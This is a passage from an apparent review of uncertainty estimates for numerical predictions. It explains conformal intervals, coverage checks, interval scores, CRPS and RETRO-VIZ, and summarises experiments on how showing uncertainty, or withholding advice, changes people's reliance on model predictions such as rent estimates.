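The method works because the new apartment's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine calibration errors. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the interval contains the true rent. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the model is poor, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration apartments and the new one is equally likely. That assumption fails if rents have risen since the developers collected the calibration data.

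With nine errors, the highest target that gives a finite interval is 90 percent. That interval uses the largest error and extends $400 either way. A 95 percent interval would need the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so the method would return an infinitely wide interval. Developers need at least 19 calibration cases for a finite 95 percent interval.

The 80 percent is also an average over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. Coverage from a single set of nine cases varies around 80 percent with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

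### Making the width informative

The interval above extends $240 either way for every apartment, whether it is a flat in a street with hundreds of similar flats or a converted boathouse. Users can learn from this interval how accurate the model is in general, but not which predictions to doubt.

Developers can fix this by dividing each calibration error by an estimate of the case's difficulty, such as the model's predicted standard deviation.

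| Error | Estimated difficulty | Error ÷ difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100 | 0.20 |
| $50 | $100 | 0.50 |
| $70 | $100 | 0.70 |
| $90 | $100 | 0.90 |
| $120 | $150 | 0.80 |
| $150 | $150 | 1.00 |
| $180 | $300 | 0.60 |
| $240 | $200 | 1.20 |
| $400 | $250 | 1.60 |

The eighth smallest ratio is 1.20, so each new interval extends 1.20 times the estimated difficulty above and below the prediction. If the difficulty is $200 for the apartment in the rental example, its interval is still $2,800 ± $240. A flat that is easier to predict, with a difficulty of $100, has an interval of ± $120, and a boathouse with a difficulty of $400 has one of ± $480.

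The conformal method keeps average coverage at 80 percent even if the difficulty estimates are worthless. The widths would then vary for no good reason and mislead users who paid attention to them. The usefulness of the widths therefore depends on the difficulty estimates.

Another option is to train a model to predict the 10th and 90th percentiles of the rent, then correct them using the calibration data. This allows lopsided intervals. If the model predicts percentiles of $2,600 and $3,100 and the correction is $30, the interval runs from $2,570 to $3,130.

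### Coverage on average and coverage for a kind of case

Suppose 80 percent of listings are ordinary flats and 20 percent are unusual homes. An 80 percent interval of ± $240 might contain the rent of 90 percent of the ordinary flats but only 40 percent of the unusual homes. Average coverage is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent, which matches the stated level even though the interval misses the rent of most unusual homes.

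Marginal coverage is how often intervals contain the true value on average across all cases, and conditional coverage is how often they do so for cases with given features. Users deciding about an unusual home, such as a boathouse, want conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that no method can guarantee it exactly for every combination of features from finite data without further assumptions. Developers can guarantee coverage for groups they choose in advance, for example by calibrating separately on unusual homes, but they need enough calibration cases in each group.

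Zhou and colleagues propose a way to find where coverage fails. They build intervals for a fresh set of cases, record whether each interval contains the true value, and train a second model to predict the probability that it does from the case's features. They then average the absolute differences between these probabilities and the target coverage. In the rental example, the result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percentage points. Half comes from intervals too wide for ordinary flats and half from intervals too narrow for unusual homes.

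### Four checks

**Coverage** is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval:

coverage = number of cases with l ≤ y ≤ u ÷ number of cases,

where l and u are the interval's lower and upper ends. If eight of ten new rents fall inside, coverage is 80 percent. Ten cases are too few for a reliable check, since intervals with a true coverage of 80 percent would still contain six or fewer of ten rents about 12 percent of the time. With 400 cases, the standard error is 2 percentage points.

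**Width** is the average of u − l. The scaled intervals for the easy flat, the apartment in the rental example and the boathouse are $240, $480 and $960 wide, an average of $560. Narrower intervals are better only if coverage is right. Coverage is also not enough on its own, because a developer could reach 80 percent by giving infinitely wide intervals for four apartments in five and extremely narrow ones for the rest.

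**The interval score** combines the two. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval),

where α is the share of cases that the interval may miss. Lower scores are better. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each dollar outside costs 10 points. The next table compares the conformal interval with a narrower one.

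| Interval | Score if the rent is $2,700 | Score if the rent is $2,500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,560 to $3,040 | 480 | 480 + 10 × 60 = 1,080 | 780 |
| $2,650 to $2,950 | 300 | 300 + 10 × 150 = 1,800 | 1,050 |

Because of the factor of 10, forecasters do best by reporting honest intervals. Raising the upper end by $1 always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 points whenever the rent is higher still. This is worthwhile as long as more than 10 percent of rents lie above the upper end. The same applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 10 percent on each side. Scores like this one, which forecasters cannot improve on average by misreporting their beliefs, are called proper.

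**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** evaluates a full distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the rent is at most x. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the true rent and 1 from there upwards. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and with z = (y − m) / s, this equals

CRPS = s × {2φ(z) + z × [2Φ(z) − 1] − 1/√π},

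where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) derives this formula from an equivalent definition that is easier to picture: the average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. In the rental example, with a standard deviation of $200 and a true rent of $2,700, this is $179 − $113 = $66.

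| Stated standard deviation | CRPS when the rent is $2,700 |
|---|---|
| none (the prediction alone) | $100 |
| $50 | $73 |
| $100 | $60 |
| $200 | $66 |
| $600 | $147 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals the absolute error when a prediction has no stated uncertainty. When uncertainty is stated, the score penalises both overconfidence and vagueness. One outcome can't show which standard deviation was right, so researchers average the score over many cases. Even then, a low average may come mostly from accurate predictions, so the CRPS is better for comparing models than for showing that a particular model's stated uncertainty is correct.

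Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, with means of 60 and 80, when the outcome is 190. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which uses only the probability given to the actual outcome, because its wider spread gives 190 a higher probability. The second does better on a weighted average of interval scores that approximates the CRPS, because more of its distribution lies closer to 190. The second forecast might have been more useful for someone planning hospital beds.

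### Why appropriate reliance depends on these checks

The optimal weight on a prediction falls as its uncertainty rises, so users who rely on a wrong uncertainty estimate will choose the wrong weight. Suppose the user's errors have a standard deviation of $300 and are independent of the model's. The model's reported standard deviation is $200, but the true figure is $400. A user who relies on the reported figure to set the weight will give the prediction 0.69 instead of the optimal 0.36. Their typical error will be $292 instead of $240, hardly better than the $300 they would get by ignoring the model.

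A researcher would call this over-reliance, although the user responded perfectly to the information on the screen. Researchers who test uncertainty displays therefore have to establish that the displayed uncertainty is correct before they can blame users for their response. Users who see many true rents may learn to discount overconfident intervals, but new users cannot.

Correct average coverage is also not enough, because a user decides about one apartment at a time. Harris and colleagues describe a check that groups predictions by their stated standard deviation and compares that standard deviation with the actual errors in each group. Predictions with a stated standard deviation of about $200 should have a root mean squared error of about $200, and those with $400 should have about $400. If the two groups are equally accurate, they deserve equal trust, even if users trust the first more.

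### Coverage guarantees and what decision makers need

Hullman and colleagues argue that conformal guarantees fit poorly with what people need when they make decisions. They write mainly about classification, where conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses for a skin condition. Most of their argument carries over to intervals.

Their central objection is that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely. Someone who has only the set therefore cannot work out which action has the best expected result, as they could with a full list of correct probabilities. They have to adopt a strategy of their own, such as checking whether the set contains the answer they already had in mind.

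If each dollar of overpricing costs the landlord three times as much as a dollar of underpricing, and the landlord relies only on the model, the best price is the 25th percentile of the predicted rents. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $200, that is $2,665. The landlord cannot calculate that percentile from an interval of $2,560 to $3,040 alone. A cautious landlord could instead minimise the worst possible loss within the interval by asking $2,680, where the largest loss from overpricing equals the largest loss from underpricing. Hullman and colleagues report a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that a strategy of this kind is optimal for people who want to protect themselves against bad outcomes, but not everyone does.

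Hullman and colleagues also object that the guarantee ignores information that the user has and the model lacks. A user who has seen the bus depot outside should no longer believe that the rent has an 80 percent chance of falling inside the interval. Predicted probabilities have the same problem. Experts are often involved because they have such information, so Hullman and colleagues want researchers to design uncertainty estimates around it. They also suggest that developers could set a minimum level of usefulness and then maximise coverage, instead of fixing coverage and then looking for useful sets.

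Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, argue for conformal methods because the coverage guarantee holds for finite samples and any underlying model, so a company can add intervals to a model it already uses. Users can also choose the confidence level that suits their decision. In two experiments that Bellotti and Zhao describe, a conformal method's coverage stayed closer to the stated level than a competing interval method's did. They still advise testing coverage on real data, because the data may not be exchangeable and the software may contain errors.

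An example from Bellotti and Zhao shows how easily people over-interpret the conformal guarantee. A conformal method returns diseases B and D for a patient, John Smith, and they write that he has one of the two with 95 percent probability. The guarantee holds on average across patients, so the probability for patients like John Smith could be much lower. Hullman and colleagues found the same misreading in applied research that describes conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

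The objection about missing probabilities is weaker for numbers than for labels, because developers can show several intervals. The nine calibration errors give intervals of ±$120 at 50 percent coverage, ±$240 at 80 percent and ±$400 at 90 percent, which roughly describe a distribution. The objections about average coverage and private knowledge still apply. A conformal interval is a good safeguard against a model that understates its errors, but it can't replace a good estimate of which cases are difficult.

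### Scoring the trustworthiness of one prediction

*To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) introduced RETRO-VIZ, a method for identifying which predictions to doubt. RETRO gives each prediction a score, and VIZ is a graph, which most users in the paper's study found helpful. The method adapts a trust score for classifiers from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018). It assumes that a prediction is more trustworthy if the model's training data includes similar cases with similar outcomes.

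To calculate the score, RETRO first removes the 10 percent of training cases on which the model made its largest errors, since similarity to those cases is no reason for trust. If there are more than 15 features, it condenses them. It then finds the training cases nearest to the new one and calculates two distances:

- d1, the average distance between the new case's features and those of its neighbours
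- d2, the difference between the prediction and the neighbours' average true value

The score is

R = −(β × d1 + (1 − β) × d2),

with β usually set to 0.5. Suppose that, after rescaling features and rents to comparable units, d1 is 0.4 and d2 is 0.2 for the apartment in the rental example. Then R is −0.3. To convert this to a scale from 0 to 1, RETRO compares it with the scores of the training cases. If those range from −1.1 to −0.1, the apartment scores 0.80.

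The researchers tested the score with nine models on each of 13 datasets, or 117 settings. They included models that were too complex, models that were too simple, and models tested on data unlike their training data. The score correlated negatively with the absolute error in every setting, as it should. The correlation averaged −0.56 and ranged from almost perfect to −0.02, for a decision tree predicting cars' fuel consumption. The score worked less well for models based on decision trees, whose predictions are always close to values in the training data, so d2 is always fairly small.

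For ten datasets, the researchers created the unfamiliar data artificially by pushing important features beyond their normal range, which a distance-based score should detect easily. The other three had natural differences, such as training on white wines and testing on red. The average correlation was −0.53 for the artificial changes and −0.47 for the natural ones, so the artificial data do not explain most of the result.

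The 41 participants in the user study were data scientists and analysts at a retailer. They saw graphs for a model that predicted store sales from five features. Each graph showed the new store and its neighbours as lines crossing one vertical axis per feature, with the score hidden. In three comparisons of two predictions, 93 to 98 percent of participants picked the one with the higher score. When asked to explain why a prediction was or was not trustworthy, 68 to 83 percent gave the expected reason.

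These results show that analysts can read the graph, but not that it improves reliance. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with the score, whatever the prediction's actual error, and participants made no sales estimates of their own. Unlike a symmetric interval, the graph can suggest whether a prediction is too high or too low. In one example, the new store was much larger than its neighbours and spent more on advertising, so its true sales were probably higher than predicted.

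The researchers planned to test whether RETRO-VIZ improves how well people and models perform together, but no such test appears to have followed. Other researchers have continued to develop scores for single predictions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts how AI models will score on benchmarks and gives each prediction a risk score, based on how much several predictors disagree and how much relevant data they have. *Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) trains a model to make a prediction and to estimate the probability that the outcome is predictable from the available features.

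A score of 0.80 has no unit, so a user cannot tell whether to expect an error of $50 or $500, and a researcher cannot check the score's coverage. Developers could solve both problems by using RETRO's weighted distance, without the minus sign, as the difficulty estimate in a conformal interval. The apartment's difficulty would be 0.3, so if the eighth smallest ratio of error to difficulty in the calibration data were $800, the apartment's interval would again be $2,800 ± $240. Apartments with less familiar features would get wider intervals.

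## What showing uncertainty does to reliance

Users may ignore or misread even a correct uncertainty estimate. Researchers therefore run experiments in which some people see only a predicted number and others also see its estimated uncertainty. Most of these experiments measure how closely people follow the prediction, but few can show whether they should have followed it that closely.

Users should give a precise prediction more weight than a less precise one. Suppose the user's errors in the rental example have a standard deviation of $300 and are independent of the model's errors. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of $80, the optimal weight on its prediction is 0.93, and the user should move from $2,400 to about $2,773. If the model's standard deviation is $250, the optimal weight is 0.59, and the user should move only to about $2,636.

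### Five displays of the same rent prediction

The rental study by McGrath and colleagues used these two standard deviations. Half of its 190 participants were mainly students and researchers, whom the team recruited through universities in 2020. The other half joined through the online platform Prolific in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions:

- the prediction alone
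- a normal curve with a standard deviation of $80
- a normal curve with a standard deviation of $250
- a curve with a long tail to the right and a standard deviation of $250
- a bimodal curve, which has two equal peaks, with a standard deviation of $250

The prediction for each apartment was the same in every condition, and the graphs marked it at the mean of the curve. In the bimodal condition, the mean fell between the two peaks, so the predicted rent was an unlikely one. For a prediction of $2,800, the peaks might be near $2,560 and $3,040, with almost no probability in between.

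Each participant priced seven apartments before and after seeing the prediction, giving 1,330 pairs of estimates. The deviation, which the researchers call the final disagreement, was $49 smaller on average among people who saw any of the four curves than among those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.004). Final estimates were closest to the prediction with the narrow normal curve, but even people who saw the bimodal curve ended up closer than those who saw no curve.

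The evidence for differences between the five conditions was weaker (p = 0.069). The study therefore suggests that showing a curve mattered, but it does not support ranking the four curves.

People with a strong background in machine learning may have paid more attention to what the curve showed. They changed their estimates most when they saw the narrow normal curve, while the other three curves had about the same effect as no curve. The other participants showed no clear pattern. Only nine people with a strong background saw the narrow curve, so this result needs a larger test.

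### How two measures gave two answers

The update, or how far people moved, did not differ significantly between the five conditions (p = 0.20). It may seem strange that people could end up closer to the prediction without having moved further, but the two measures depend on where people started. For anyone who moves toward the prediction without passing it,

final disagreement = initial disagreement − update.

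The next table uses invented averages to show how a $49 difference could arise.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with a curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreement | $600 | $580 | −$20 |
| Update | $400 | $429 | +$29 |
| Final disagreement | $200 | $151 | −$49 |

Part of the gap comes from chance differences in where the groups started, and the rest from how far they moved their estimates. Initial disagreement did not differ significantly between the real groups either (p = 0.28), but a difference too small to detect can still contribute to the result.

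Updates are also likely to vary more between people than final disagreements do. One person may start $1,000 from the prediction and another $100 away, so their updates will differ greatly even if both finish near it. The reported test implies a standard error of about $17 for the $49 difference. If updates varied three times as much, the standard error for the difference in updates would be about $51, and a $29 difference could not be distinguished from chance.

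The results also conflict because the researchers used different tests. For final disagreement, they reported a comparison between "any curve" and "no curve", but for the update they reported only a comparison of all five conditions, which is less sensitive to an effect that all four curves share. Even final disagreement missed the usual 0.05 threshold on the five-condition test.

The same study also found the reverse pattern. People who had lived in or around Cambridge made smaller updates than people who had not (p < 0.0001), but their final disagreement was about the same. They already knew something about local rents, so they started closer to the model's predictions. A researcher who looked only at updates might have concluded that these people resisted the model. The weight of advice would have adjusted for the starting distance, but the study did not use it.

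### What the rental study leaves out

McGrath and colleagues measured how much people relied on the model, not whether they relied on it appropriately. The seven apartments were hypothetical, the analysis used no true rents, and the bonuses rewarded copying the model whatever the curve looked like. They studied agreement with the model to separate the effect of uncertainty from the quality of the predictions.

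They also drew the curves by hand instead of calculating them from the model's errors. The same prediction cannot have a standard deviation of both $80 and $250, so at least one group saw a false estimate. In the three practice examples, the model was off by $84, $40 and $510. An error of $510 is more than six standard deviations on the narrow curve, which should almost never happen. The people who followed the model most closely may have trusted a curve they had good reason to doubt after seeing the practice examples.

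To judge appropriateness, researchers would need true rents, honest estimates of the model's error, and an optimal weight for each condition.

### Adding an interval to a forecast

Much larger experiments also found that people follow a number more when it comes with a statement of uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People forecast the results of sports games, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's survey answers, and earned money for accurate forecasts. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two studies, from a human advisor.

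For an American football game, some participants read only that the model's best prediction was 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose between their own forecast and the model's for each item. In two studies, participants could instead revise their forecast, and the researchers calculated the weight of advice.

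In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it included an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. This consistency is good evidence by itself that intervals make people follow advice more, because if intervals had no effect, at least 11 of 12 independent studies would point in this direction only about 0.3 percent of the time.

These studies also measured how much people relied on the advice. One of them varied the quality of the advice, and the effect of showing an interval did not depend on that quality. This suggests that an interval can make people follow both good and bad advice more. Such a change helps people who underuse a good model, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

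Gaertig and Simmons offer two possible explanations. An advisor who admits uncertainty may seem more credible than one who claims to know exactly what will happen. People may also use the interval to check their own number. In the rental example, an 80 percent interval of $2,544 to $3,056 excludes the user's guess of $2,400, so the user may conclude that the guess was unreasonable. Someone who guessed $2,600 may feel free to keep it.

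### Violin plots and question marks

A display's effect on people can also depend on whether the prediction is certain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2023), using a linear regression that predicted the percentile ranks of applicants to a graduate school. Participants first saw ten examples with the applicants' actual percentiles. For each new applicant, they then chose between the model's prediction and their own estimate.

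The experiment compared three ways of presenting the prediction:

- the number alone
- a violin plot, whose shape is widest at the most likely values
- the number with a row of question marks, in which more gold marks meant more uncertainty

Each participant used all three, with three applicants for whom the model was fairly certain and three for whom it was not. The researchers ran the experiment with 50 people and repeated it with 27 others and different applicants. The next table shows how often participants adopted the model's prediction. The gap is the difference in adoption rate between certain and uncertain predictions, in percentage points.

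| Display | First group: certain | First group: uncertain | Gap | Second group: certain | Second group: uncertain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 59% | 58% | 1 | 56% | 38% | 18 |
| Violin plot | 65% | 53% | 12 | 69% | 44% | 25 |
| Question marks | 74% | 52% | 22 | 70% | 30% | 40 |

Both displays made people more likely to adopt the certain predictions. Averaged over the two displays, the odds of choosing the model rose by a factor of 1.56 in the first group and 1.85 in the second. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect for the uncertain predictions in either group.

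The gaps are more informative than these separate results because a larger gap means that people distinguished more between predictions with different stated uncertainty. In both groups, the gap was smallest with the prediction alone and largest with question marks. The effect of the display depended significantly on the model's uncertainty in both groups (p = 0.006 and p = 0.029). But each group saw only six applicants, so unusual features of a few cases could have influenced the results.

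Question marks may have worked better because people could read them at a glance. Participants who used them mentioned the level of uncertainty more often when explaining their choices. The violin plot changed behaviour less but received better ratings on several statements about trust, such as whether the model was reliable, so a designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen it.

This study comes closer to measuring appropriateness than the rental study does, because the researchers stated that people should adopt predictions with low uncertainty and reject those with high uncertainty. The rule for uncertain predictions is doubtful, because such a prediction can still be better than the user's own guess. Even on the uncertain cases, participants' average errors were about 5 percentile points lower when they could see the model's predictions than when they saw only information about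 the applicant.

The researchers also compared people's final estimates with the applicants' actual percentiles. Adding a violin plot or question marks did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the prediction alone. The displays therefore seem to have changed which predictions people adopted without detectably improving their final estimates.

### Forecasts of hospital beds

In contrast, Leffrang and Müller, in *Should I Follow this Model?* (2021), found that one display made people follow a model less. They showed 79 students charts of the number of hospital beds that COVID-19 patients had occupied in unnamed countries. The students forecast the numbers 7, 14 and 21 days ahead, saw a model's forecast, and could then revise their own. The model's forecast appeared in one of three forms:

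- a single line
- a line with a shaded band for the 95 percent interval
- an ensemble display, which showed 20 possible futures as separate lines

Each student saw different displays for different countries. With the ensemble display, students' final forecasts were about 45 percent further from the model's than with the single line, and they changed their initial forecasts less. The shaded band had no detectable effect on either measure. But the experiment could have missed a change of about 20 to 25 percent in the distance between the final forecasts and the model's, so it doesn't rule out an effect like the one in the rental study.

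The size of the effect on revisions is harder to interpret. The researchers analysed the logarithms of the revisions, after adding 0.001 to each so that they could include students who had not changed their forecast. No revision then becomes −6.9, while a revision of 20 becomes 3.0. If another 8 percent of the forecasts had stayed the same instead of changing by 20, the average would have fallen by 0.79, which is the whole observed effect. The ensemble display may therefore have made a few more students decline the advice without affecting how much the others revised their forecasts.

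Leffrang and Müller also measured how much people relied on the model, but they knew the true numbers and reported the forecasts' accuracy. The median error was 17.7 for the students' initial forecasts and 10.9 for the model's, so the model was usually better. The mean errors were about equal, at 31.5 and 33.2, because of a few very large mistakes. Following the model less probably made a typical forecast worse, but someone who mainly wanted to avoid large mistakes had less reason to follow it closely.

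Leffrang and Müller (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, compared the same three types of display in a later experiment with 239 participants. They found a U-shaped relation between the display and forecasting performance, and they recommend interval plots. Because this study measured performance as well as the use of advice, it tests more directly whether a display helps. It also suggests that a more noticeable display of uncertainty is not always better.

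### Displays that help people make decisions

People may need an uncertainty estimate even when they are not deciding how far to adjust their own guess toward a prediction. For example, a tenant who can pay at most $3,000 needs to know the chance that the rent is higher.

A quantile dotplot lets people estimate such chances by counting dots. It divides a distribution into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each, so with 20 dots, each stands for a 5 percent chance. If the standard deviation is $200, about three of the 20 dots lie above $3,000, and the tenant can see that the apartment is probably affordable.

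McGrath and colleagues review several experiments that tested displays by the quality of people's decisions:

- **Error bars:** In a 2006 study by Roulston and colleagues, participants decided when to salt roads on the basis of a weather forecast. They made more profit in the game when they saw error bars as well as the forecast. Adding explicit probabilities did not help further.
- **Simple displays and full distributions:** In a 2016 study by Greis and colleagues, players of a farming game earned more when weather forecasts included uncertainty. They did best with a simpler display than the full distribution.
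- **Quantile dotplots:** In a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues, people decided when to leave to catch a bus. Their decisions improved over time with every display of uncertainty, and quantile dotplots gave the most consistent performance.

These experiments had a rule for scoring decisions, so they could show that people used the information well. In this sense they measured appropriate reliance, but they did not measure how much weight people gave a prediction compared with their own estimate. A display that helps someone catch a bus may not help them combine their rent estimate with a model's.

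Padilla, Castro and colleagues studied charts that combined several forecasts of COVID-19 and found a trade-off between how much people trusted a chart and how well they performed with it.

### Why the effects point in different directions

The next table compares the main experiments. "Following" means whichever measure of reliance the researchers used.

| Experiment | What the display added | Measure | Effect on following |
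|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | a probability curve | final disagreement | increased |
| McGrath and colleagues | a probability curve | update | no detectable effect |
| Gaertig and Simmons | an interval in words | mostly a choice between two numbers | increased in 11 of 12 studies |
| Zhao and colleagues | a violin plot or question marks | choice between two numbers | increased for certain predictions only |
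| Leffrang and Müller | a shaded interval | revision and final distance | no detectable effect |
| Leffrang and Müller | 20 possible futures | revision and final distance | decreased |

The measures explain some of the differences, as the rental study shows, but they can't explain why the ensemble display reduced following, because it did so on both measures the researchers used.

The display is a more likely reason. Most of the other displays show one number or line clearly, so people can easily copy it. Twenty lines make uncertainty hard to overlook, but they may also make the central forecast harder to read. Leffrang and Müller favor the explanation that people notice the uncertainty and then discount the advice, but they acknowledge that the extra lines may have confused people instead. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by printing the forecast as a number beside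 every display.

Wording may matter too. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found in *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* (2013) that people reported more trust in intervals labelled "best case" and "worst case". Adding a single forecast to the display made no difference to their trust.

The tasks also differed. Unlike participants in the other experiments in the table, the students had no financial reward for accurate forecasts. They forecast a series of numbers from a chart, so they could continue the curve by eye and may have felt less need for the model.

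Another possible explanation is what people assume about a prediction's error when they see no uncertainty estimate. Suppose a user's own errors have a standard deviation of $300 and are independent of the model's. If the display shows a standard deviation of $200 for the model, the user should give the model's prediction a weight of 0.69.

| Error the user assumed for the model | Best weight under that assumption | Best weight after seeing the display | Right response |
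|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.36 | 0.69 | follow more |
| $100 | 0.90 | 0.69 | follow less |

The same display should therefore make some people follow a model more and others less. This could explain why even the wide curves in the rental study brought people closer to the model. The three practice errors had a root mean square of about $300, so a standard deviation of $250 may have been reassuring. Researchers could test this by asking participants how large an error they expect before showing them the display.

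People may also interpret the same statement of uncertainty differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, whereas people usually see confidence as a sign of expertise. This finding could help explain why admitting uncertainty sometimes makes advice more persuasive, although the study measured perceived expertise, not reliance.

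Finally, uncertainty in the task can make people doubt themselves as well as the model. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), asked people to decide how many loaves a bread shop should order each day. Daily demand varied either between 450 and 550 loaves or between 50 and 950. Participants never saw an uncertainty estimate, but they could learn from daily sales how much demand varied.

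Participants adopted an AI system's suggested order in 37.5 percent of rounds when demand was steady and 48.3 percent when it was volatile. Yet they trusted the AI less at the end when demand was volatile (3.8 versus 4.8 on a seven-point scale). One explanation is that volatile demand also made them less sure of their own orders.

This study compared people's profits with the AI's, which gives evidence of whether their reliance was appropriate. Following every suggestion would have raised average profits by about 3 percent with steady demand and 27 percent with volatile demand. People therefore relied on the AI too little in both conditions, so the higher adoption rate was a change in the right direction. Altintas and colleagues note that in earlier work by Dietvorst and Bharti, people instead resisted algorithms more when outcomes were less predictable.

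### Advice from language models

Recent experiments with language models provide only indirect evidence about numerical predictions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* measured how much weight people gave to numerical forecasts, but it compared sources of advice, not displays of uncertainty.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* examined uncertainty in a task with right and wrong answers. Participants read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups rated their own reliance similarly, at 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 respectively on a scale from 10 to 50. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but the type of explanation had no detectable effect on their confidence. These self-reports do not show how much participants actually relied on the AI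 or whether that reliance was appropriate.

### Withholding uncertain advice

Developers can use abstention, which means having a system withhold an uncertain prediction instead of showing that it is uncertain. This could prevent people from following bad advice, but it might also change how they respond to the advice they still receive.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this second effect with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, received a message from the AI, and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would give advice when it judged that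 its advice would help.

The researchers withheld advice at random so they could study how people reacted to sometimes getting no advice, without also changing the quality of the advice. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
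| Rated themselves as financially skilled (top 30 percent) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups of participants (p = 0.016). In the less confident group, the fall from 73.4 to 68.1 percent could be due to chance.

The increase among self-rated experts seems to come mostly from abstention preventing a decline. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7 percent of the time early in the experiment and 41.4 percent later on. Among experts who experienced abstention, acceptance went from 60.6 to 67.2 percent.

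Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating advice every time is tiring, especially for people who already have a firm opinion. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But reduced effort accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the total increase of about 15, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

The study mainly measured how much people relied on the AI. An exploratory analysis also found some evidence of more appropriate reliance, since abstention improved the final accuracy of self-rated experts compared with its effect on other people (p = 0.036). Because the AI's advice was always sound, the experiment could detect under-reliance but could not show whether abstention makes people more likely to accept bad advice later.

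Withholding uncertain advice has another drawback when the advice is a numerical prediction, because even an inaccurate prediction can improve the user's estimate if the user gives it a small weight. Suppose a rental website hides its predictions for converted boathouses. For these homes, the standard deviation of the errors is $600 for the model and $300 for the user, and their errors are independent.

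| Weight the user would have given the prediction | Typical error with the prediction | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (optimal) | $268 | $300 |
| 0.25 | $270 | $300 |
| 0.40 | $300 | $300 |
| 0.69 | $426 | $300 |

Hiding the prediction helps users who would have given it a weight above 0.40 and hurts those who would have given it less. The average weight in the meta-analysis of advice-taking was 0.39, almost at the break-even point. Before hiding uncertain predictions, a developer should therefore test whether users already give these predictions less weight when they can see the uncertainty.

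## Reliance on an interval: its width and the source of its uncertainty

Some systems predict a range, such as "between $2,300 and $3,300", instead of a single number. Reliance is then harder to measure, because a user can respond sensibly to a range without moving toward any particular number in it.

### The midpoint convention

Calculating a weight of advice requires the advice to be a single number. Holstein and colleagues, who studied ranges in two house-price experiments, used the midpoint. The midpoint of $2,300 to $3,300 is $2,800, so a user who moves from $2,400 to $2,500 has a weight of 0.25, the same as if the model had predicted $2,800.

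Users may not take the midpoint of an interval as the advice. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts with high certainty that a used car will sell for either $17,000 or $23,000. The model gives the midpoint, $20,000, a very low probability.

The next table shows how much the interpretation matters. It assumes that the user's first guess is $2,400, that their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $300, and that the model's information is independent of theirs. The best answer is the one with the smallest expected squared error.

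| How the user reads "$2,300 to $3,300" | Best final estimate | Weight on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The middle 80 percent of a normal curve | $2,549 | 0.37 |
| Every rent in the range is equally likely, and none outside it is possible | $2,578 | 0.44 |
| The rent is at one end or the other, with equal probability | $2,312 | −0.22 |

Under the last reading, the user should move away from the midpoint, because their own guess makes the lower end far more plausible. A researcher who discards negative weights would exclude this answer.

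Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people varied substantially in the distributions they perceived behind numerical ranges. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that people were more likely to infer a flat or overly spread-out distribution when an interval had a low chance of missing the true value than when the chance was moderate, such as 25 percent. Participants who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall, but were more likely to infer a flat distribution.

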